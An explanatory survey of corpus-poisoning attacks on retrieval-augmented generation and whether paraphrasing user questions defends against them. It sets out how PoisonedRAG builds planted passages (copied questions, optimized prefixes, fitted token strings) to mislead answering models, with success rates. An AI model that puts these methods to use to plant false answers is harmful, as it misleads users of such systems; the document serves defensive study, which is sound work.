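# Query paraphrasing and rewriting as defenses against corpus poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation

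## What is query-targeted poisoning, and what does rewriting the question change?

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and giving them to a large language model, which writes the answer. Developers use RAG to supply a model with facts that are newer than its training data or from a specialized field, and to reduce made-up answers. Bing Search and Google's AI Overviews rely on it.

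The same arrangement gives anyone who can add text to the collection some influence over the answers. Corpus poisoning is the planting of passages in the collection to change what the system retrieves and answers. A query-targeted attack builds its poisoned passages around the wording of one known question, called the target question. A query-agnostic attack does not rely on knowing what people will ask.

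Query paraphrasing is a defense against attacks that depend on a question's exact wording. The system rewords each question before searching, so it searches with a sentence the attacker may never have seen, and passages built for the original wording may not be retrieved. In its simplest form, this adds one language model call per question and leaves the collection, the search software and the answering model unchanged.

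### From the question to the answer

Take the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the running example of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, which they present as the first attack of its kind on RAG. The question goes first to a dense retriever, a search model that turns pieces of text into vectors (embeddings) in such a way that texts with related meanings tend to lie close together. The retriever scores each passage by comparing two vectors:

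score(question, passage) = sim(E(question), E(passage))

Here E is the encoder that produces the vectors, and sim is a measure of closeness such as cosine similarity or the dot product. Some retrievers use one encoder for both questions and passages, and others use a separate encoder for each. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k. In the default PoisonedRAG experiments, k is 5 and the collection holds 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages that accompany a question set called Natural Questions (NQ). The system then puts the five passages and the question into a prompt, with an instruction to answer from the context. If one passage states that Sam Altman has been CEO since 2019, the model should answer "Sam Altman".

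The model receives only the top-k passages, so a poisoned passage ranked below them does no harm. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a system embeds its passages in advance and stores the vectors in an index, but embeds each question as it arrives. A defender can therefore change the question with little computation, while changing the passages means reprocessing millions of stored texts.

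### The two conditions a poisoned passage must meet

The attacker in PoisonedRAG picks a target question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook", and plants a few passages for that question in the system's document collection. He cannot read the collection or query the answering model, but he can edit Wikipedia or publish web pages that the system will later collect. In a company, the attacker could be an insider. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia documents, and their attack needs only a handful of short texts per question.

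Zou and colleagues write the attacker's problem as an optimization in which the attacker chooses the planted passages to maximize the share of target questions that receive the target answer, given that the model sees only what the retriever returns. Each passage must therefore meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the passage scores high enough against the target question to enter the top-k. The generation condition is that the model produces the target answer when it reads the passage. For the second condition, they require the passage to mislead the model when it is the only context, reasoning that such a passage will more often lead to the target answer when it appears among others.

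The two conditions can conflict. A passage containing only the target question will score extremely well because it matches the question exactly, but it gives the model no false claim to repeat. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each passage from two parts. A language model writes one part, a text of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The other part is meant to make the passage rank highly, and its form depends on what the attacker knows about the retriever.

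In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the retriever and places the target question, word for word, at the start of the passage. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a system uses a publicly available retriever, and optimizes the opening text to maximize the whole passage's score against the target question. This takes about 26 seconds per passage in the reported experiments, while copying the question takes almost no time. Both versions match the passage to one wording of the question, either by copying its text or by tuning toward its vector, and rewording the question interferes with that match.

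Zou and colleagues ran comparisons that show how much each part contributes, using five planted passages per question and PaLM 2 as the answering model. In the table, "retrieved" is the average share of the five planted passages that reached the top five, and "misled" is the share of target questions that got the attacker's answer.

| Content of the planted passages | NQ: retrieved / misled | HotpotQA: retrieved / misled | MS-MARCO: retrieved / misled |
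|---|---|---|---|
| Target question only | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| Misleading text only | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| Both (black-box PoisonedRAG) | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

In the first row, the retrieval condition is met but the generation condition is not. A jailbreak optimizer adapted as another baseline failed on retrieval instead. None of its passages reached the top five in any of the three collections, and it misled the system on 1 or 2 percent of questions.

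The middle row is the most relevant to paraphrasing. On NQ and MS-MARCO, the copied question at least roughly doubles the number of poisoned passages retrieved, which gives the attacker an advantage that a defender could remove. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several places, the misleading text is retrieved on its own and the copied question adds almost nothing. Even on NQ, the misleading text alone produces the wrong answer on 69 percent of questions. Because it is about the subject of the question, it stays on topic when the user phrases the question differently.

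PoisonedRAG is one of several attacks that require the attacker to know the exact question. Chen and colleagues, who group published attacks by what each requires, put PARADOX, GARAG and HijackRAG in the same category. Others, such as DIGA, need only a set of questions on the topic. Chen and colleagues' own attack, MIRAGE, requires no knowledge of user questions and optimizes its passages against a range of model-generated questions.

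### Where the paraphrasing defense came from

Paraphrasing entered this literature as a defense against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) studied jailbreaks made by an optimizer that appends a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments), mostly gibberish, to a harmful request. The idea for the defense came from computer vision, where researchers had passed suspect images through a generative model that encodes and then rebuilds them, hoping to remove the tampering. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the whole prompt before the target model received it. They expected the paraphrase to preserve a natural instruction but garble a sequence of tokens that works only if every token is in place.

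On the model Vicuna-7B, paraphrasing reduced the share of successful attacks from 79 percent to 5 percent, the same rate as for harmful requests without a suffix. On Guanaco-7B, the share fell from 96 to 33 percent, compared with 31 percent without a suffix. A third model, Alpaca-7B, complied with 95 percent of harmful requests even without an attack, so paraphrasing could do little to restore refusals, and the rate fell only from 96 to 88 percent. Part of this drop came from GPT-3.5 declining to paraphrase requests it recognized as harmful, which the paper describes as a possible second benefit.

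They also found that paraphrasing harmless instructions lowered the quality of the answers by around 10 percent, and by 15 percent for Guanaco. They therefore thought the defense was most realistic when applied to prompts that a detector had already flagged as suspicious. They then tried an adaptive attack, which is designed by someone who knows which defense is in use. With full access to the paraphrasing model, they found an input that made it output a chosen 10-token adversarial string exactly. They thought the attack looked much harder without that access, but left the question open.

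Later uses of paraphrasing also apply it to the text that carries the attack. Following earlier work on prompt injection (instructions smuggled into text that a model processes), *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) paraphrases inputs written to get hateful, toxic or spam content past a model acting as a classifier. It has GPT-4o paraphrase each input, then checks whether the classifier now labels it correctly.

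Zou and colleagues adapted the defense to RAG by paraphrasing the user's question instead of the attacker's text. They leave the planted passages as they are because rewriting a whole collection would cost too much. In their example, "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" becomes "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?" The copy of the original question at the start of a black-box passage then no longer matches the query word for word, and a white-box passage is optimized for a vector slightly different from the one the system searches with.

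Paraphrasing can destroy a jailbreak prompt, but it leaves a poisoned passage unchanged and can only steer the search elsewhere. If the passage is still retrieved, the model receives the misleading text exactly as the attacker wrote it. The refusal that Jain and colleagues counted as a bonus also disappears, since a question about OpenAI's CEO gives the paraphraser no reason to refuse. However, the attacker no longer controls the paraphraser's input, so he cannot feed it a crafted string and has to prepare his passages for wordings he can only guess at. Poisoned passages are also less fragile than gibberish jailbreak suffixes, which rewording reliably breaks because they depend on exact tokens. A copied question followed by a few fluent sentences is ordinary prose, and the retriever compares it with the new question using a measure designed to overlook differences in wording.

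The PoisonedRAG test uses the paraphrase both to search and as the question the model answers. A system could instead search with the paraphrase and show the model the user's original question. The choice may matter a little. Zou and colleagues suspect that a copied question at the start of a passage also helps persuade the model. That effect might weaken if the model is answering a differently worded question, but they do not test this separately.

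### Rewriting, expansion and two defenses with similar names

Query rewriting is any change to the question before retrieval. Paraphrasing is rewriting that keeps the question's meaning and rough form. Other kinds shorten the question to keywords ("OpenAI CEO") or split a compound question into parts and search for each. Query expansion adds text, such as related terms or a draft answer written by a language model, and usually keeps the original question. Expansion can leave every word of the target question in place, in which case any protection must come from the added text. Some systems search with several versions of a question and merge the results. Many of these techniques came into use to improve search, so any effect on poisoning is a side effect.

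Paraphrasing the retrieved passages is a separate defense that acts later. The system searches with the original question, and a model rewrites the top-k passages before the answering model reads them. Since the passages have already been ranked, this cannot keep a poisoned one out. Chen and colleagues tested it against seven attacks on a collection of biomedical literature, and in every case the poisoned document reached the top five exactly as often as with no defense. Paraphrasing does change the text the answering model reads, but this doesn't always help. One older attack plants passages full of optimized, garbled tokens. After paraphrasing, its success rate among retrieved passages rose from 38 to 46 percent, perhaps because the rewriting made the garbled text readable.

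In the PoisonedRAG paper, "knowledge expansion" means retrieving more passages so that clean ones outnumber the planted ones. Chen and colleagues call this context expansion. Unlike query expansion, it leaves the question unchanged. With five planted passages and k raised to 50, about a tenth of the context is poisoned, but Zou and colleagues still measured a 41 percent success rate for the black-box attack on HotpotQA.

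### How the experiments keep score

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions for which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. Zou and colleagues count a success when the target answer appears as a string in the model's output, so "The CEO of OpenAI is Tim Cook" counts as "Tim Cook". They checked this method on NQ by reading the answers themselves. The two sets of results were mostly within a few points of each other, but for Vicuna-7B under the white-box attack, ASR was 96 percent by string matching and 88 percent by human reading. If a defense lowers ASR by five or ten points, the drop is about as large as that difference.

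Retrieval has its own measures. Precision is the share of the top-k that is poisoned, and recall is the share of the planted passages that made it into the top-k. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an attacker plants five passages and four of them reach the top five, precision, recall and F1 are all 4/5. In the default PoisonedRAG setting, with five passages planted and five retrieved, the three numbers are always equal, and the paper reports only F1. If the retriever returned ten passages, including all five planted ones, recall would be 1, precision 0.5 and F1 about 0.67.

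The retrieval success rate is a coarser measure. It is the share of target questions for which at least one poisoned passage reaches the top-k. Some papers call this Recall@k, which is easy to confuse with the recall just defined. An average F1 of 0.8 could mean that four of five planted passages got through for every question, a retrieval success rate of 100 percent. It could also mean that all five got through for 80 percent of questions and none for the rest, a success rate of 80 percent. The difference matters to a defender because a fifth of the questions are safe in the second case.

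Chen and colleagues plant one document per trial, so the retrieval success rate is the natural measure for them. They leave ASR undefined for attacks that are never retrieved, and their published percentages are consistent with counting only the trials where the poisoned document reached the top five. On the biomedical collection, MIRAGE got its document into the top five in 757 of 1,000 trials and has an ASR of 78.34 percent as judged by a model, which corresponds to 593 of those 757 trials. Counted over all 1,000 trials, as Zou and colleagues would count, the ASR is about 59 percent. The choice matters for paraphrasing because paraphrasing acts mainly on retrieval. If rewording the question kept half of the poisoned documents out of the top five, an ASR counted only over retrieved documents might not change.

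## Why would a reworded question miss a poisoned passage, and why does it often still find it?

A poisoned passage reaches the language model because it scores higher against the question than competing clean passages. Rewording the question changes all these scores, and the defense works if enough clean passages then outscore the poisoned one. How many can do so depends on how far the rewording moves the question's vector, and for unit-length embeddings a short calculation gives the limit.

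### How much a rewording can change a margin

Many systems scale every embedding to length 1. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) does this with BGE-M3, an open embedding model whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions. Each text is then a point on a sphere, and the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity. The cosine also fixes the straight-line distance between the two points:

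distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine)

Identical vectors have a cosine of 1 and a distance of 0. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, according to *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026), a study of systems that reuse stored answers for similar questions.

Write q for the target question, p for a poisoned passage and d for a clean passage that competes with it. The margin of p over d is the difference between their scores:

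margin = E(q)·E(p) − E(q)·E(d) = E(q)·(E(p) − E(d))

Now replace q with a reworded question q'. The vectors of the passages stay where they were, so the margin changes by

change = (E(q') − E(q))·(E(p) − E(d))

A dot product can never exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), which gives a limit:

size of change ≤ distance(q, q') × distance(p, d)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the two wordings of the question have a cosine of 0.95, a distance of 0.316. Suppose also that the poisoned passage p and the clean passage d have a cosine of 0.7, a distance of 0.775. The product of the two distances is about 0.245. If p leads d by more than that in similarity to the original question, no rewording at that distance can put d ahead.

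The limit is the worst case for the attacker, and typical changes are much smaller. To reach it, the question's vector would have to move exactly along the line from p to d, which is unlikely because the paraphrasing model has seen neither passage. If the vector moved in a random direction in 1,024 dimensions, the typical change would be about 1/32 of the limit, or 0.008 in the example. Real rewordings don't move vectors at random, because they change things like length and formality that affect many texts in similar ways. The typical change is therefore probably between the random figure and the limit.

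If p's vector matched the question's exactly, p would score 1 before the rewording and 0.95 after it, while d would start at 0.7. The initial margin of 0.3 is above the limit of 0.245, so d couldn't catch up. Real poisoned passages match less closely because they also have to carry the false claim, and that gap gives paraphrasing a chance to work.

Some retrievers don't scale their vectors to a common length, so a passage can also score well by having a long vector. Contriever, the default retriever in the PoisonedRAG experiments, uses unscaled dot products. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) links Contriever's weakness against optimized passages to this. A long vector raises a passage's score against every question that lies at a similar angle, so rewording the question does little to remove the advantage. When Zou and colleagues switched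 from dot products to cosine similarity, the share of white-box passages reaching the top five fell from 100 to 92 percent on NQ and from 94 to 76 percent on MS-MARCO. The black-box passages did no worse on either dataset. This is consistent with the white-box passages ranking higher partly because of their vector length, though the experiment did not isolate that effect.

### Why one clean passage overtaking is not enough

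Even if a rewording makes a clean passage outscore p, the model may still read p, because p leaves the top-k only when at least k other passages score higher. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that k is 5, p scores 0.82, and the best clean passages score 0.78, 0.77, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.71. After a rewording, p scores 0.75 and the clean passages score 0.79, 0.77, 0.76, 0.73 and 0.70. Three clean passages now outscore p, but it is still fourth, so the model will read it.

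The relevant margin is therefore over the kth-best competitor, and it is usually wider than the margin over the best. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, write the same condition as a cutoff that the planted text's similarity must exceed. Their attacker can't read the collection, so he doesn't know the cutoff and pushes the similarity as high as he can. This will often leave him with more margin than he needs.

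Planting several passages makes the defender's job harder. If poisoned passages fill all five retrieval slots, a clean passage that ranks above the weakest of them replaces only that one, and the model still reads four false passages and one true one. To clear the context completely, five clean passages would have to rank above the best poisoned one.

### What ties a passage to a question

A poisoned passage can get its retrieval score from at least three things: wording copied from the question, a string of tokens fitted to the embedding model, and shared subject matter. Rewording the question affects each differently, and the effect also depends on the retriever. BM25, the standard word-matching method, scores a passage by which of the question's words it contains, giving rare words more weight.

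| Tie | Rewording with a dense retriever | Rewording with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | Weakens it somewhat, since the copy still asks the same thing | Removes the credit for each replaced word |
| Fitted token string | Moves the vector the string was tuned to; how much this hurts varies by model | Little to disturb, since the odd tokens rarely match a question's words |
| Shared subject matter | Mostly leaves it in place | Leaves names and terms without synonyms in place |

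The most obvious effect of paraphrasing is to weaken the match between the question and a passage that copies its wording. The paraphrase in the OpenAI example spells out "CEO", so the only informative word it shares with the original is "OpenAI". Under BM25, the copied question at the start of a black-box passage no longer gets credit for "CEO". But a clean passage that uses "CEO" loses the same credit, and any passage that spells out the title benefits, whether it is clean or poisoned.

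An attacker can also write a malicious document without copying the question into it. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes a text generator rewarded for making malicious documents similar to a question. In early runs it copied the question into the document, so the researchers added a penalty for overlapping words. With the penalty, the generator has to make the document similar in other ways, which leaves much less copied wording for a paraphrase to disrupt.

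A fitted string can also tie a passage to a question, even if the string means nothing to a human reader. Chang and colleagues study planted instructions, such as a command hidden in an email, that have nothing to do with the user's question. Unmodified, these texts never reached the top results in any of 11 standard collections. Repeating the question in front of them improved retrieval only modestly. A prefix of as few as ten tokens, found by querying the embedding model repeatedly, brought retrieval close to 100 percent across the collections and eight embedding models. Finding the prefix cost as little as $0.21 per target question on OpenAI's embeddings.

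In that attack, the planted text is retrieved almost entirely because of the string, so it would drop out of the results if rewording the question made the string ineffective. In PoisonedRAG, by contrast, the misleading text is about the question and often reaches the top five without a copied or optimized opening.

Rewording a question may not stop a retriever from finding a fitted string, even though such strings look like gibberish. Li and colleagues fitted 50 strings to groups of training questions, planted them in the corpus, and then searched with questions that had not been used in the fitting. On NQ, at least one string reached the top 20 results for 95 percent of the new questions when the retriever was Contriever. The figure was 21 percent for BGE-M3, 5 percent for Qwen3-Embedding and zero for GTE. The last two are newer retrievers built on large language models. When the strings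 were used against a retriever other than the one they were fitted to, the success rate was below 1 percent for every pair tested.

Changing the embedding model easily breaks the strings, but changing the question doesn't always. A string that works on Contriever for a question it wasn't fitted to will probably also work for a paraphrase of one it was. On the newer retrievers, the strings worked for a much narrower range of questions, so rewording could plausibly be more effective there, but the experiment did not test paraphrases of the questions used for fitting. Attackers can also make a passage match more wordings by optimizing it over several at once, as *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) does.

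### The rewording has to keep the meaning

Rewording is a difficult defense because it must preserve the meaning of the user's question, and a good dense retriever places questions with the same meaning close together. Developers usually train these models on pairs, pulling a question's vector toward a passage that answers it and pushing it away from passages that don't. Since people ask for the same thing in many ways, a retriever that sent each phrasing to a different region would work poorly. For the defense to work, rewording must change whether the retriever finds poisoned passages without stopping it from finding clean ones.

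Rewording the question more heavily can move its vector further, which raises the limit on how much the margin can change. But it also makes the system more likely to search for something other than what the user asked, in which case it may miss the clean passages as well as the poisoned one.

Copying the question into a poisoned passage also gives an attacker an advantage over passages that contain the correct answer. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that a model trained to place paraphrases together won't necessarily place a question near its correct long answer, since the two are worded so differently. A question can therefore be closer to another question than to its own answer.

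Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, measured how strong this effect is in current models. To test whether an instruction such as "retrieve the answer" makes an embedding model look for answers rather than similar text, they had GPT-5.4-mini paraphrase each question and added the paraphrase to the collection as a distractor. They then searched with the original question and checked whether the real answer still came first.

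On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the correct paragraph first for 72.4 percent of questions. Adding paraphrases to the collection cut that to 1.4 percent, and the model typically returned the paraphrase instead. Adding the same number of unrelated questions lowered the figure only to 68.5 percent, so the size of the collection was not the main cause. On a set of science exam questions, all eight models tested scored low even without paraphrases, and adding them removed most of what was left.

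The experiment searches with the original question for a paraphrase stored in the collection. The paraphrasing defense roughly swaps these roles, so the system searches with a paraphrase while the collection holds a copy of the original. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, although models that add an instruction to the search question aren't perfectly symmetric. If the attacker planted only a copy of the question, rewording should rarely move it out of first place.

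A black-box PoisonedRAG passage, however, also contains false text after the copied question. Its vector reflects both parts, so it should be further from the paraphrase than the copied question alone would be. In the experiment, with one paraphrase per question in the collection, the correct paragraph was still in the top five for 77.8 percent of questions, compared with 91.8 percent before the paraphrases were added. The answering model might therefore receive both the planted claim and the true one.

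Myntti and colleagues reduced the effect by retraining the same model. After they fine-tuned it with paraphrased questions as examples of what not to retrieve, the correct paragraph ranked first for 47 percent of questions despite the distractors, and ordinary retrieval hardly got worse. A retriever trained this way might rank a passage that copies the question lower, even if the user's query is not reworded. They did not test it on poisoned passages, and it would presumably do little against a fluent false answer that does not copy the question.

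### How far paraphrases move a question

Several recent measurements suggest a value for the distance between wordings used in the calculation above. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.94 between "weather India" and "India weather forecast", which is a distance of 0.35. The system it describes treats any two questions with a similarity above 0.90 as the same and returns the stored answer.

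In *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025), paraphrases written by a language model typically had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the original text. The similarity dropped when the paraphrase was much shorter or longer than the original. If this also holds for questions, cutting one down to keywords or padding it out should change its embedding more than an ordinary paraphrase does.

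Some paraphrases are further from the original wording. Using the larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B, *SPARTA* (2025) chose 0.825 as the cosine threshold that best separates paraphrases from other text pairs, though 0.8 worked about as well. About a third of the pairs above that threshold were not real paraphrases. At a cosine of 0.8, the distance between the wordings is 0.63, and the largest margin that a rewording could overturn in the invented example rises from 0.245 to 0.49.

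These cosines come from different models, so they can't be compared directly. Li and colleagues retrained a small Qwen3 embedding model so that the average cosine between two randomly chosen financial documents fell from 0.801 to 0.139, while its retrieval quality on that collection stayed the same. A cosine of 0.9 means two texts are nearly identical in a model that spreads texts widely, but much less similar in one that crowds them together. The defense depends on how far rewording moves the question compared with the gaps between passages in the same model.

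In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) used the language model Gemma 3 to paraphrase the sentence pairs in standard similarity tests. The paraphrases changed most of the words, with an average edit distance equal to 81 percent of the sentence length, and a model acting as judge rated their closeness in meaning at 4.26 out of 5. On the paraphrased pairs, five embedding models scored 1.7 to 5.1 points lower, on a 100-point scale, at matching human ratings of similarity. Wording therefore has some effect on embeddings even when meaning is preserved, but the effect in these tests was modest.

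In the measurement closest to the defense, Li and colleagues paraphrased search questions and recorded the relative loss in nDCG@10, a score that is higher when relevant passages rank near the top of the first ten results. The loss was 13 to 20 percent on MS MARCO, where questions average 6 words, and about 3 percent on HotpotQA, where they average 17.6. The loss on NQ, where questions average 9.2 words, fell in between. They suggest that long questions have redundant words, so changing a few matters less. Larger Qwen3 models handled spelling mistakes better than smaller ones, but their advantage on paraphrases was weaker and varied between question sets.

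A loss of 13 to 20 percent is enough to affect the ranking of a poisoned passage that only narrowly outranks clean ones. However, the test included only clean passages, so the loss it measured was in finding those. Some of the loss probably comes from bad paraphrases. The researchers translated questions into another language and back, or used an older paraphrasing model. One paraphrase changed "why does king from tekken wear a mask", a question about a video game character called King, into a phrase about "the King of Tekken". A current language model would probably preserve the question's meaning better, so it might also move its embedding less.

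### Where the defense has its best chance

Paraphrasing helps most when the poisoned passage barely made it into the top-k. This is more likely when the collection holds many strong clean passages on the subject, since any of them could outrank it. It is also more likely when the planted text is off-topic and depends on a string fitted to the target queries, provided that such strings have little effect on other queries with the retriever in use. An attack on a well-documented subject, with one planted passage and a small k, would be close to ideal for the defender.

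The opposite case is an obscure question with few good clean passages, for which the attacker has planted several fluent texts. The fifth-best clean passage may then be barely relevant, so rewording the question can change the order of the results without retrieving better passages.

The three question sets used to test PoisonedRAG fall at different points between these cases. MS-MARCO questions are short, and most of the misleading texts are retrieved only if they begin with text copied from the question or optimized for retrieval. HotpotQA questions are long, and a misleading text on the same subject is nearly always retrieved without such an opening. If the geometry is a good guide, rewording the question should remove poisoned passages from the results most often on MS-MARCO and almost never on HotpotQA.

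## How much did paraphrasing reduce the original attack?

When Zou and colleagues tested paraphrasing against PoisonedRAG, the retrieval results followed the pattern expected from the geometry. Rewording the question kept out more poisoned passages on MS-MARCO than on NQ, and none on HotpotQA. But the effect was small, and both versions of the attack still produced the attacker's answer on at least 79 percent of the reworded questions in every collection.

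### The test and its results

The test used 100 target questions from each collection, all with short factual answers. Each question had five planted passages built for its original wording. GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases of each question. It was told only to paraphrase, so it could reuse the original words. Contriever retrieved five passages for each paraphrase, and PaLM 2 used them to answer the paraphrased question.

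| Question set | Attack | ASR before | ASR after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Black-box | 97% | 87% | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| NQ | White-box | 97% | 93% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | Black-box | 99% | 93% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | White-box | 94% | 86% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MS-MARCO | Black-box | 91% | 79% | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| MS-MARCO | White-box | 90% | 81% | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The attacker plants five passages and the system retrieves five, so multiplying F1 by five gives the average number of poisoned passages retrieved. For the black-box attack on MS-MARCO, paraphrasing reduced that number from about 4.5 to 3.5. This is the largest change in the table, but on average most of the retrieved passages were still poisoned.

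The copied question in a black-box passage kept most of its effect after paraphrasing, which was meant to make it useless. On MS-MARCO, the copied question had raised F1 from 0.36, for the misleading text alone, to 0.89. Paraphrasing removed 0.19 of that 0.53 gain, a little over a third. On NQ, it removed 0.13 of a 0.48 gain, just over a quarter. This fits the embedding experiments, in which a copy of a question stayed very close to its paraphrase.

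Planted passages are rarely retrieved for questions on other subjects. Zou and colleagues also searched with 1,000 NQ questions that the attacker had not targeted, and planted passages turned up for 0.3 percent of them in the black-box attack and 0.9 percent in the white-box attack. Their one printed example is a passage about the number of Death Stars in Star Wars, retrieved for a question about the number of seasons of *The Clone Wars*. A paraphrase of the target question matches the planted passage much more closely than that question did.

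Paraphrasing displaced white-box passages less than black-box ones on NQ and MS-MARCO. When Zou and colleagues removed the optimized opening, 93 percent of the remaining texts still reached the top five on NQ, compared with 48 percent for the black-box texts. The white-box remainders reached the model more often but misled it less often, which suggests that the optimizer had altered the whole passage and not just its opening. If so, the match between passage and question does not depend on one copied sentence that a paraphrase can undo.

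The averages do not show how the attack's failures were spread across the questions. On NQ, 13 percent of the paraphrases did not produce the black-box attacker's answer. This could mean that 13 of the 100 questions were safe under all five paraphrases, or that 65 were safe under only one of the five. Paraphrasing each question once would give the same average protection in both cases, but in the second case the system's operator could not count on any particular question being safe.

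The samples are also small. A rough calculation that counts each target question once gives a standard error of 3 to 5 points for each drop in ASR. This estimate is cautious because the same questions are used before and after paraphrasing, and each has five paraphrases. The 4-point drop for the white-box attack on NQ could easily be chance, but chance is less likely to explain drops in all six comparisons.

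### How many poisoned passages the attack needs

In a separate experiment without paraphrasing, Zou and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five that the model reads. The table gives the ASR for the black-box attack first and the white-box attack second.

| Poisoned passages among the five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% / 40% | 54% / 51% | 44% / 35% |
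| 2 | 76% / 67% | 64% / 75% | 65% / 56% |
| 3 | 84% / 83% | 78% / 91% | 84% / 75% |
| 4 | 90% / 92% | 88% / 93% | 93% / 87% |
| 5 | 100% / 97% | 100% / 94% | 99% / 93% |

Removing one of the attacker's five passages lowers the attack's success rate by 1 to 12 percentage points. With two removed, the attack still succeeds on 75 to 91 percent of questions. The drops are larger when few passages remain. On NQ, going from two passages to one lowers the success rate by nearly 30 points, and removing the last one lowers it by another 40 or more. Paraphrasing removed at most one passage on average, and the first passage removed is the one that reduces success the least.

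The two tables together give a rough estimate of how much of the drop in ASR came from retrieval. For the black-box attack on MS-MARCO, interpolating between the rows suggests that going from 4.5 passages to 3.5 should lower ASR by about 7 points. The observed drop was 12. On NQ, the expected drop is between 6 and 7 points and the observed drop was 10. For the white-box attack, the expected drop is 1 or 2 points on NQ and 4 on MS-MARCO, and the observed drops were 4 and 9.

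This estimate assumes that every question loses the same number of passages. If paraphrasing removed all five for a few questions and none for the others, retrieval would account for more of the drop. But that can't explain the drop on HotpotQA, where F1 stayed at 1.00 and ASR still fell by 6 and 8 points.

### Why success fell on HotpotQA when retrieval did not

On HotpotQA, paraphrasing changed the question PaLM 2 had to answer, but the model still received essentially the same five planted passages, perhaps in a different order.

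Random variation in the model's output is probably not enough to explain the drop. Zou and colleagues ran PaLM 2 at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its answers nearly repeatable. In another experiment, raising the temperature to 1.0 changed ASR on HotpotQA by only one or two points.

The attacker's method of selecting passages is a better candidate explanation. The attacker tests each misleading text on a language model with the original target question, and replaces the text if the model doesn't give the target answer. On HotpotQA this took 1.24 tries on average, so roughly one draft in five failed. The remaining texts have passed a test with only one wording of the question, and some may have passed narrowly.

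Some planted texts are certainly borderline. In one NQ failure that Zou and colleagues describe, the text claims that the acetate ion has been renamed the sulfate ion, so it contains both the correct answer and the false one. GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer. With texts like this, a small change in the question could change which answer the model gives. The copied question may also have less influence on the model's answer once the user's question is worded differently, but this can explain only part of the drop, because the white-box attack lost slightly more.

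Some attacks may have failed because the paraphrase changed the question. For example, a long HotpotQA question becomes a different question if the paraphrase drops one of its facts. A failed attack also doesn't necessarily mean the user got a correct answer, because the model is instructed to say "I don't know" if the context holds no answer. The paper gives no accuracy figures for paraphrased questions.

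Scoring answers by string matching adds further noise to the attack success rate (ASR). *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) reran PoisonedRAG on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and NQ, with Llama-3-8B as the main answering model. Its HotpotQA figures imply that at least 13 of the 100 answers contained the attacker's string even without any poisoned documents. Some HotpotQA questions ask the model to choose between two names, and an answer that mentions both would count as a success for the attacker. A paraphrase that leads to shorter answers could therefore lower ASR without making the system safer.

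The available data can't separate these explanations, but the difference matters for how a developer builds the defense. If the HotpotQA gain comes from the model reading a new wording, a system that searches with the paraphrase but shows the model the user's original question would lose that gain. Changing what the model reads seems to help in other tests. *Confundo* (2026), which presents a later attack, compares paraphrasing the question, the retrieved passages, and both, and finds that paraphrasing both protects best.

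### Retests with later models

Zou and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2024, and it appeared at USENIX Security in August 2025. The paraphrasing test relies on PaLM 2 and GPT-4, both from 2023. No one can now repeat the test exactly, because Google has withdrawn PaLM 2.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, came closest to repeating the original experiment. They again used the NQ collection and Contriever, but with cosine similarity instead of the dot product, and retrieved five passages per question. GPT-4o-mini (2024) both answered the questions and judged whether the attack had succeeded. They chose 100 target questions for which the system did not already give the attacker's answer, and averaged the results over five runs.

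In this retest, paraphrasing had almost no effect. The attack success rate stayed at 62 percent for the black-box attack and fell from 64 to 63 percent for the white-box attack. The share of correct answers fell from 27 to 25 percent under the black-box attack and rose from 25 to 27 percent under the white-box attack.

Even before paraphrasing, the attack succeeded much less often than the 97 percent reported in the original paper, although nearly all the planted passages still reached the top five results. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the answering model's settings. The scoring may also have contributed, since a judging model can distinguish a response that gives the false answer from one that only mentions it. The lower starting rate could explain why paraphrasing had so little effect. If the least convincing passages already failed to mislead GPT-4o-mini, there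 were fewer borderline cases in which rewording the query could change the answer.

It is uncertain how far the result carries over to other models. Zhang and colleagues also ran the attacks on ten answering models, but without paraphrasing or any other defense. All ten were vulnerable, though Claude resisted much better than the rest. All of these models are now more than a year old.

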